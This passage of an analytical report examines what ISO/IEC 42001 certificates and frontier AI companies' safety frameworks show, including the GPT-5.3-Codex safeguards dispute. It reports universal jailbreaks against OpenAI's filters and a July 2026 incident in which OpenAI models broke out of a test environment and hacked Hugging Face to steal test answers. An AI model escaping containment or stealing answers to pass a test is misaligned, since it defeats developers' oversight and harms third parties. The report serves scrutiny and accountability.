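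The control that deals most directly with testing, A.6.2.4, is a single sentence that requires the company to define and document its verification and validation measures and to specify criteria for using them. (Verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use.) The guidance in Annex B is more detailed, but it is worded as what a company "should" do or "can" include. Companies may modify this guidance and don't have to explain in the statement of applicability which parts they left out.

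Set against the choices that can turn a weak result into a pass, the controls and guidance leave most of the decisions with the company:

| Choice | What ISO/IEC 42001 provides | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | A documented assessment against the company's own criteria | Which risks it identifies and how much risk it accepts |
| Test data | Guidance to consider how well the data represent the intended use | Which benchmark, and how much of it to run |
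| Runs | Event logs at least while the system is in use | How many test runs to do, and which to discard |
| Threshold | Guidance to document criteria, such as acceptable error rates | The acceptable rate |
| Publication | Technical documentation for each relevant group of readers | Whether a buyer sees the test records |

The guidance on missed targets also gives companies a choice of responses. If a system cannot meet the documented criteria, the company should reconsider or manage the deficiencies in its intended use, its performance requirements and its handling of the effects on people. A company might withdraw the assistant from hospitals, which would be a real safety measure, or it might decide that its performance requirement had been too strict. Both responses can fit the guidance, and only the dated records would show whether the company changed the threshold after seeing the result.

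The standard's example of a performance criterion is the F1 score, which shows how much can depend on the company's choice of metric. Suppose the assistant has a filter for dangerous requests. Precision (P) is the share of blocked requests that were dangerous, and recall (R) is the share of dangerous requests that the filter blocked. The F1 score combines them as 2PR / (P + R). A filter with 95 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall scores about 0.74, as does one with those two figures swapped. If the company requires a score of 0.7, both filters pass, although the first lets through 40 per cent of dangerous requests and the second only 5 per cent. Under Annex B, the company should consider the impact of each kind of error before it settles on this metric. The annex doesn't rank the two kinds, and no general standard could, because a filter that blocks too much is a serious fault in some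 products and a minor nuisance in others.

An auditor can still use the guidance, which calls for assessment methods that reflect real use as closely as possible and for evaluation data chosen to make the assessment more complete and reliable. If the company sells its assistant in Portugal but tests it only in English, an auditor could reasonably ask how that testing fits the guidance.

ISO and IEC cover testing methods in documents separate from ISO/IEC 42001. One of them, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), uses the risks of an AI system to identify suitable test practices. ISO/IEC 42001 predates it and incorporates only one other document into its requirements, a standard on AI terminology. A 42001 certificate is therefore no evidence that a company tests the way the newer document describes. European standards bodies adopted 42001 without modification in March 2026,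 so a certificate to the European edition shows the same things.

### From first audit to recertification

Sigman describes an audit in two stages. In the first, which typically takes one or two days, the auditor reads policies and other documents to judge whether the management system is designed well enough for a full audit. In the second, which typically takes one to three weeks, auditors interview staff, observe processes and collect evidence that the company does what its documents describe. The certifier issues the certificate once the company has dealt properly with any nonconformities (requirements it failed to meet).

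For the invented assistant, the auditor might read the testing procedure in stage one and ask for the file on version 4 in stage two. The procedure requires the assistant to give no harmful answers to 50 dangerous requests. The file records 50 requests, no harmful answers and a manager's signature, so the company has followed its procedure. Sigman's account includes no step in which the auditor repeats the 50 requests or tries new ones.

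Auditors also work from samples. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems, the test files for 4 of them are defective, and the auditor picks 5 systems at random. The chance that the auditor sees none of the defective files is (36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36), or about 57 per cent. An auditor who concentrates on the riskiest systems is more likely to find a defective file if the defects are in those systems, and less likely if the company has taken the most care over their files.

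The certificate lasts three years. The certifier makes a shorter surveillance visit in each of the second and third years, focusing on operation, performance evaluation and improvement and checking only a sample of the Annex A controls. A full recertification audit follows. If each visit covered 13 of the 38 controls, chosen at random, the testing control would have about a one in three chance of being checked in a given visit and about a 57 per cent chance of being checked in at least one of the two. A certifier can guarantee better coverage by planning the visits together.

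Between visits, the company has to audit itself at planned intervals and report the results to its managers. These internal audits matter for AI because a developer may replace its model several times in the three years that the certificate stays valid. The certificate covers the management system, so a new model does not cancel it if the company takes the model through the same process. *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that no widely adopted standard fully addresses how to keep a model's performance consistent when a company retrains it. The certificate's date gives no information about the current model, so a reader who wants to know about that model has to ask for its test results.

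### What certifiers have to do

The rules for certifiers come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for auditing management systems, and from an AI supplement, ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025). To prevent conflicts of interest, the supplement bars certifiers from advising their 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out those clients' internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It also requires certifiers to carry insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to their clients' turnover.

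Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems, though the wording could mean one year on top of the four. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, risk assessment and the client's line of business. Until the end of 2027, a team leader who lacks the required experience of AI management audits can substitute audits of information security systems.

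These qualifications are reasonable for checking whether a company follows its procedures. They are less adequate for judging whether a test of a model's biological knowledge used enough elicitation, which few people can do well. The certifier can bring in technical experts, but their doubts may not amount to a nonconformity if the standard does not require any particular level of elicitation.

A client can also keep information from the auditors. Before the audit, the certifier has to ask whether any relevant material, including source code, raw data or records of how well controls work, is too sensitive to show. It then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on the certifier's judgement, and the two items that 42006 adds to the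 certificate do not include a note of what the client withheld.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability on which it rests, so a buyer can ask for that document. It must also state that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services. A company that prints "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the box of an AI product is therefore using the certificate in a way that its text rules out. A product can be certified under a separate scheme, in which the management certificate can serve as one piece of evidence.

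Accreditation is the main way to find out whether a certifier follows these rules. India's accreditation body, NABCB, publishes the checklist it uses, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). For each requirement, the certifier cites the part of its own documents that meets it, and NABCB's assessors mark the entry yes or no and add comments. Many of the requirements concern money and independence. For instance, the certifier has to show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. If it has carried out internal audits for a client, the recognised remedy is to wait at least two years before certifying that client's system.

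A review of documents shows only what a certifier promises to do. According to Sigman, accreditation also involves watching the certifier carry out an audit, and the accreditation body repeats the process every year. An unaccredited certifier may work just as carefully, but the buyer has to take its word for how long the audit took, who did it and whether it had helped write the policies it audited.

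The difference between accredited and unaccredited certification has already caused confusion. Sigman reports that, before the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 was out, one organisation claimed to be the first certified to it. BSI (2025) warned of a possible "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers as firms rushed to advertise AI audits. Schellman and BSI both sell accredited certification, so they gain when buyers distrust unaccredited certificates. Buyers can check for themselves, however, because an accredited certificate names the accreditation body. Certifiers may also offer a public way to confirm that a certificate is still valid, such as the client directory described in Schellman's *ISO Business Policy*.

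### Reading a real scope statement

ServiceNow, which sells workplace software and develops some of its own AI models, publishes the scope of its certification in a footnote to an article about responsible AI. Almost every phrase in the one-sentence footnote limits what the certification covers.

ServiceNow's certification "is limited to the Artificial Intelligence Management System". The auditors certified how the company runs its AI work, which doesn't show how any of its AI agents behave.

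The management system supports "ServiceNow AI", which includes agents, tools and utilities that provide automation across the company's platform and business unit features. This description is broad enough for a customer to reasonably infer that the main AI features are in scope, but it names no individual product or model version. A customer who depends on a particular agent or a recently launched feature would have to ask ServiceNow whether it is covered.

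The footnote then mentions both "internally developed and third-party AI models". For third-party models, ServiceNow's management system can cover how the company selects, builds on and monitors them, but not how the original developers trained and tested them. A control in Annex A requires a process to ensure that the company's use of suppliers' products fits its approach to responsible AI. A supplier's own certificate may help with that, but it does not cover the supplier's customers. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a Q&A about the cloud company's certificate, tells customers that they are not certified by association.

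ServiceNow holds the certificate "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider". ISO/IEC count developers, designers and testers among producers, and companies that offer AI platforms, products or services among providers. Customers and users of AI have a separate role, which the footnote does not list. If ServiceNow used another company's AI to screen its job applicants, the certificate would appear not to cover that use.

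The last phrase identifies the statement of applicability as version 1.0, dated 22 August 2025. A customer needs that document to see which controls ServiceNow excluded and why, and can use the reference to request the right version. The version number also matters for later comparisons, because a company may add or drop controls when it revises its statement.

ServiceNow's footnote is more informative than many announcements. In January 2025, Anthropic announced an accredited certificate from Schellman and described it as independent validation of a comprehensive framework for managing AI risk (Anthropic, 2025). The announcement lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements. The standard requires a company to define how it tests, but "rigorous" is Anthropic's word, and no clause sets a level of rigour that an auditor could check. The announcement doesn't give the certificate's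 scope, but it directs readers to a website where the certificate is available.

Other public pages do not settle which products Anthropic's certificate covers. Anthropic's help article on its certifications is about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the company's programming interface, and refers users of the free and individual paid plans to a different page. The article therefore does not show whether the certificate covers the consumer products. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an industry body's public register, names the standard and gives a date of October 2025, but lists no products and states no scope. AWS likewise refers readers to the certificate for the list of services it covers. In each case, a buyer can easily find the claim "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" but must take at least one more step to learn what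 the certificate covers.

### Following the NIST framework

A company that says it follows the AI RMF is referring to a set of outcomes under four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's attitude to risk. Map covers the setting in which the system will work, including its purpose and whom it could harm. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks identified under Map, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them and who will do it. For the invented assistant, the company would put somebody in charge of release decisions under Govern, identify weapons requests as a risk under Map, and run the test with 50 requests under Measure. Under Manage, it would decide whether the results were good enough for release and what to do if a harmful answer was found later.

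Companies can adapt the framework through profiles, which apply the four functions to a particular use, sector or technology. NIST published one for generative AI in 2024. A company can also write a current profile of what it does now and a target profile of what it wants to do, then work on the gap between them. This makes the framework useful to organisations at different stages, but it also means a company can truthfully say it uses the framework before it has done most of the work.

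The NIST AI RMF has no official certificate, and Sigman notes that it lacks an internationally accepted certification. A consultant can still review a company against the framework and issue a report, but no accreditation system comparable to the one for ISO/IEC 42001 backs that report, so its weight depends on the consultant's method and independence.

What a claim to follow the framework shows therefore depends heavily on its wording. A hypothetical company that says "Our AI programme is aligned with the NIST AI RMF" could have achieved nearly every outcome, or could have only arranged its policies under the four headings. If another hypothetical company said "We assessed version 4 of our assistant against every outcome under Measure, and here are the six we have not met", an outsider could check the claim. Both companies could be using the framework as NIST intended, because it does not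 require them to achieve every outcome or to publish their progress. NIST is revising the framework, so a useful claim would also name the edition.

MEASURE 1.1 is the provision most relevant to selective testing. It calls for the company to choose ways of measuring the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant. Any risks or aspects of trustworthiness that the company will not or cannot measure should be "properly documented". If the company behind the invented assistant had identified requests in Portuguese and requests rephrased after a refusal as risks, but had tested neither, it would have to record that to follow this provision. An outsider who obtained the record would learn about gaps that a list of passed tests does not show.

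ISO/IEC 42001's statement of applicability doesn't have to show which risks a company left untested, because it lists controls. A company that applies the testing control has nothing to explain there, however many risks its tests leave out. MEASURE 1.1 in the NIST AI RMF covers individual risks, so a company that follows it has to record the ones it doesn't test.

NIST does not require the company to publish the record of unmeasured risks that MEASURE 1.1 calls for, and the record will omit any risk that nobody mapped. It also covers only whole risks. If the company ran its test for weapons requests three times and kept only the clean run, it did measure that risk and has nothing further to document under MEASURE 1.1. Two other provisions are more likely to bring the discarded runs to light. MEASURE 2.1 covers documentation of the test sets, metrics and tools, and MEASURE 1.3 involves independent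 assessors or internal experts who did not work on the system as front-line developers and might well ask about the other two runs.

NIST also publishes suggested actions for following the framework. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest by a US privacy organisation, includes the suggestion that companies document the assumptions behind their measurements, to make sure that proxies accurately reflect what they stand for. For a quiz about laboratory protocols, a company would write down why a model that fails the quiz could not help somebody build a weapon. Another suggestion is to include test scenarios that differ from the system's normal operating environment. Both would make a weak test easier to spot, but the framework is voluntary and these are only suggestions within it.

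Some companies may rely on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to support a claim about NIST, or the reverse. NIST hosts a table that matches items in the AI RMF with clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs Govern 1.3, on fitting the amount of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance, with the clauses on risk criteria, assessment and treatment. The match is good, but both texts leave the organisation to set its own tolerance. The table helps a company avoid duplicating paperwork. It shows that two provisions deal with the same subject, but not that a company that satisfies one has satisfied the other.

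### The case for process standards

Supporters of process standards can give good reasons why ISO/IEC 42001 contains no pass marks. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a sole trader with a chatbot to a developer of the largest models, and no single failure rate would suit them all. Fixed tests also go out of date quickly, while a requirement to choose suitable tests and review them can last much longer. If the standard had included the biology questions that Anthropic later retired, certifiers would now be approving models on a worthless test.

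Process standards also make particular people responsible. ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign responsibility for the management system, and designated managers have to accept the remaining risks. If the assistant later causes harm, an investigator can find out who accepted the risk and what information they had at the time. In a company with no such system, there may be no test plan to compare with the results, and it may be unclear who made the decision. A certificate is evidence that these records exist, at least for the systems the auditors sampled. Without such records, selective testing would be very hard to detect.

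Critics say that buyers take the certificate as proof of a safe product, and the way companies advertise it does encourage this. BSI's announcement states that certification lets organisations demonstrate that their AI systems "are developed and managed responsibly, transparently, and ethically". A company could satisfy the standard and still keep its test results from customers, which most people would not call transparent. AWS is more careful, and describes its certificate as validation that it is "taking proactive steps" to manage risks and opportunities. These statements show how companies present certificates, but it would take a survey to find out how many buyers misread them. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a warning about product labels on every certificate, evidently because the risk of misreading was thought to be real.

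The defence explains why a general standard leaves the pass marks to each company, but not why a certified company should keep its own pass marks private. A company that applies the testing control has already written down its measures and criteria, because the auditor needs to see them. It could publish most of them beside the certificate with little extra work, holding back only details that would help an attacker. A buyer could then judge whether zero failures in 50 English requests was a meaningful test.

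## How do AI companies decide that they have followed their own safety policies?

Anyone can read the safety policies that developers of the largest models publish, but it is harder to find out whether the developers follow them. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the company's own staff choose most of the tests, interpret the scores and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders see the policy and a system card, and have to work out whether the company's decision follows from them. In February 2026, a dispute over one OpenAI model depended on whether a phrase in one column of a table also limited the column beside it.

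### From a threat to a safeguard

A safety policy links a threat to a safeguard through several inferences. The company describes how a model could contribute to severe harm and sets a capability threshold at the point where this becomes a serious possibility. It usually can't test for the capability directly, so it runs proxy tests. Its experts then judge whether the scores mean the model has crossed the threshold. If they think it has, the policy requires certain safeguards, and somebody must decide whether those work well enough.

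OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows most of these steps for cyber attacks. The model, released in February 2026, is built for programming. OpenAI studied past cyber attacks that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced ways to exploit software flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or escape notice. The company's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets the capability threshold. A model reaches the "High" level, one below the top level of "Critical", if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

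OpenAI used professional-level hacking puzzles to test a model's ability to find exploits, CVE-Bench (a benchmark of flaws in web applications) to test its consistency, and the Cyber Range (a set of 15 simulated networks) to test its ability to carry out complete attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent on CVE-Bench and completed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios. The Cyber Range scoring is cautious for a test of danger, because a model completes a scenario if it succeeds in just one of 16 trials. A model that succeeds one time in ten would still pass about 81 per cent of the time.

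OpenAI treats success on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It had rated the preceding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because the model was not consistent enough. That model scored 87 per cent on CVE-Bench, 3 percentage points below its successor. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer on the Cyber Range, where the newer model completed 12 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. OpenAI's written account doesn't give a pass mark for either test, so readers can't tell how close GPT-5.2-Codex came to a High rating.

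OpenAI also acknowledges that CVE-Bench covers only flaws in web applications, which matter less to serious attackers than flaws in operating systems. A model that was excellent at attacking operating systems but mediocre at attacking web applications could fall short on this test and be rated below High unless the experts noticed.

Judging whether safeguards are adequate leaves even more room for discretion. OpenAI's policy requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Outside testers who attacked one of the main filters made 21 submissions, of which 6 were complete universal jailbreaks (methods that get past a safeguard for many different requests) and 14 were partial ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, built another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. Given up to 200 tries per request, it worked on 78 per cent of the requests in a test set.

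OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, mainly because such jailbreaks take effort to find and because it also monitors accounts for suspicious activity. This is plausible, since somebody making hundreds of attempts is easier to catch, and each try with the jailbreak would work less than 1 per cent of the time if every request in the institute's test were equally hard and every try independent. But OpenAI published no success rate at which it would have judged the safeguards insufficient, although its policy calls for staff to identify a threshold for how effective each safeguard must be.

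### Who chooses the tests and who can change the rules

Of the three companies, OpenAI comes closest to fixing a score in advance. Its staff set "indicative thresholds" for automated tests before running them, but a score above a threshold is not decisive. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, considers all the available evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's top leadership decides.

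Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in October 2024. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its change log that such tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold of concern, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Anthropic now has to argue that its models are safe enough. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is adequate. The officer also makes judgement calls on what the policy means, and so can interpret a rule and help approve a release under it. As a check, at least 200 employees see the unredacted risk report, and roughly once a year an outside reviewer assesses whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right.

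Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risks are acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. This can be sensible, since an alert that comes much too early is of little use. But an outsider would need the old threshold, the new one and the evidence for the change to tell whether the company was correcting the threshold or moving it for convenience. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

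| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tests? | Company staff; the Safety Advisory Group can ask for more | Company experts | Company staff, with outside experts as needed |
| Does a score fixed in advance rule out a danger? | Partly: the group may rely on indicative thresholds but also uses its judgement | No: the company makes a case from all the evidence | Partly: alert thresholds exist, but the company can move them |
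| Who decides? | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| How can the rules change? | The company revises the policy and keeps a change log | The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates |

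All three policies also allow rivals' behaviour to affect the decision. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must announce the change, remain more protective than that developer and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can already do. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve a decision that depends heavily on such comparisons. A model could therefore meet one of these policies with weaker safeguards than it needed a month earlier, even if the model and its test results had not changed.

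### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. For models rated High in this area, OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards against misuse by outsiders and, if the company uses the model internally at large scale, safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or evading monitoring.

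The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation five days after the release. The accusation mattered legally because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

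OpenAI had already defended itself in a note in the system card, where it called the policy's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The policy defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a serious cyber attack. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

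The policy uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in its description of the risk, not in its list of required safeguards. The relevant table has separate columns for the threshold, the risk and the safeguards. According to the risk column, a model that could bypass monitoring, in conjunction with long-range autonomy, might undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy.

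OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the policy, which tells staff to choose safeguards by first working out how a risk could plausibly come about. If a risk requires autonomy, there is little point in guarding against it in a model without autonomy. A second table, on less mature areas of research, includes a row for long-range autonomy, which proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for models rated High in any main category. On the critics' reading, this row would add little for cybersecurity but would still matter for biology.

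A third table fits the critics' reading better. It lists claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are adequate, including that the model cannot act autonomously. This suggests that the requirement applies first and that OpenAI must then argue in a formal report that the model is too limited to do the harm. OpenAI read the policy as requiring no such report. The difference mattered because OpenAI concedes in the system card that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not have been adequate for such a report.

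Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the policy "doesn't look ambiguous to me". On the text alone, Calvin has the better case, because a reader could not have learned from the safeguards column of the narrower rule that OpenAI may well have intended. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from before the dispute, pointed out that cyber was the only category to trigger safeguards of this kind.

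Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked this autonomy, because one of the company's earlier, less advanced models already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

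The system card contains evidence both for and against the model's long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy also includes deceiving people where an attack requires it. Command-line tasks don't test deception, so they can't establish full autonomy or show that the model is unable to deceive people.

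OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. If OpenAI had treated autonomy the same way as cyber capability, the misalignment safeguards would have applied even on its own reading of the policy. There may be a good reason for the difference, but OpenAI did not give one in the card.

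Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law lets companies choose their own plans and change them as needed. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. If OpenAI had done so a week earlier, the charge of breaking the policy would have been much weaker, even though the model and its safeguards would have been the same.

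### After the dispute

The dispute produced no public ruling, and California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet new legal requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic also handles some legal duties in separate documents. A claim that a company "followed its safety framework" can now refer to more than one document.

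The missing safeguards became an issue again in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models reportedly worked on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI learned of the hack only a week after it happened.

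The July breach shows that the kind of harm the safeguards are meant to prevent can begin during a company's own testing. It involved newer models, so it does not establish that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex.

The breach also started an argument about whether the models had reached the policy's Critical level, at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Several experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached it. Johnston agreed, but noted that this could be disputed because the flaws involved might not have been severe enough to meet the "all severity levels" wording. OpenAI did not answer the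 question directly at the time. In August, it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its next model, Astra. It paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring the model's actions in all agentic uses, including training and testing, with a process for interrupting dangerous actions. In February, OpenAI had said that its after-the-fact monitoring could not prevent harm in this way.

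The policy's duty to halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, so whether a partial pause satisfied the policy depends on when OpenAI did this. Specifying a safeguard is easier than showing that it works. The policy separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI decides whether they are sufficient.

### Do the published results support the conclusions?

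The critical essay on danger testing that compared Anthropic's and METR's scores also reviewed company reports from 2025. It found that the published results mostly did not support the companies' conclusions about safety, and that the companies rarely stated what result would have changed those conclusions. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of its biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model still fell short of the dangerous level. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic reported thresholds for many tests on Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not say what the thresholds meant or which tests had determined its conclusion.

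Some of this has improved. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI explains the limits of each cyber test and how the three tests combine. For one biology test it gives an indicative threshold of 36.4 per cent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Elicitation also looks better. The 2025 essay criticised tests in which models sometimes gave up too early, a problem that real users can fix. Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted it when it quit.

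However, the test setup can affect scores a good deal. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86 per cent of Irregular's network attacks, while an older model, GPT-5.2-thinking, solved 100 per cent when run with different software. The difference may reflect the software rather than the models.

The complaint still applies to OpenAI's assessment of whether GPT-5.3-Codex could speed up AI research. The threshold is the ability of a high-performing mid-career research engineer, which OpenAI ruled out on the basis of two tests. Its written explanation compares the model's scores with those of earlier models. This shows that the new model was not much better, but not that any of the models was below the threshold. One of the tests has 20 problems from OpenAI's own work, each of which had taken a team more than a day. It counts only one attempt at each problem, a method the 2025 essay had criticised.

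In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's own threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy updates that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

By September 2026, the criticism in its original form no longer applied to OpenAI's cyber rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model meets the Critical threshold, so the company isn't relying on low scores to call it safe. Readers now have to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough, which requires knowing how OpenAI tested them. Two Stanford researchers complained that the GPT-6 Astra system card did not always explain its test methods properly, which suggests that the old problem persists.

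### How the policies score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve company policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It uses 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. It records a score, the reasons for it and supporting quotations for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

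The scores were low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. This shows that the individual improvements are feasible, though not necessarily that one company could easily adopt them all. The gap between the combined best practice and the median company was widest in governance, where they scored 75 per cent and 20 per cent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

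These percentages measure what companies have written down, not how safe their models are, so a company that tests carefully but describes its methods briefly would score poorly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the scoring is subjective. They also note that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study predates the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies, so its ranking may be out of date.

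Its findings on vague wording are more relevant to compliance claims. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development, and a company can hardly violate a commitment worded that way.

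A numerical limit is easier to check but can still be weak. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI set a limit of 50 per cent dishonest answers on one public benchmark, so a model could meet it while answering dishonestly 49 per cent of the time. Because the benchmark was public, outsiders could repeat the test, but developers could also train a model to do well on it. METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists xAI's policy among those with provisions on accountability and updates, but not among the eight with conditions for halting development or the seven that deal with elicitation.

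### Rules that change near a release

Companies sometimes change a rule shortly before it would apply. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders in general. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. That argument may be right, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic would have made the change if it had already met the old standard.

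OpenAI updated its whole policy on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. The new version dropped persuasion as a tracked risk. It also dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, one of which OpenAI had given GPT-4o for persuasion. OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It moved persuasion to other policies.

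In other cases, a company relaxed a rule after failing to meet it. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It then extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The delay seems trivial, and outsiders would probably never have learned of it if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

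The largest change came in February 2026, with the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks acceptably low. The third version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI, a research organisation, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about these constraints was better than promises the company would not keep. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

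Anthropic has also redefined its threshold for automated AI research several times. Under the July 2026 version, AI has to contribute to roughly doubling the pace of progress compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools kept it at its earlier level, AI would have doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but the model would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic defends this by saying that the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress that keeps accelerating, which a steady pace does not show.

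The timing of a change proves little by itself. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, and companies release models so often that almost any revision will come shortly before a release. Not every revision weakened the rules. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports. The July version reduced the number of employees entitled to see the unredacted reports, but also required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version. The change log lets readers weigh each change. Stelling and colleagues found that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment.

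### Ratings given as a precaution

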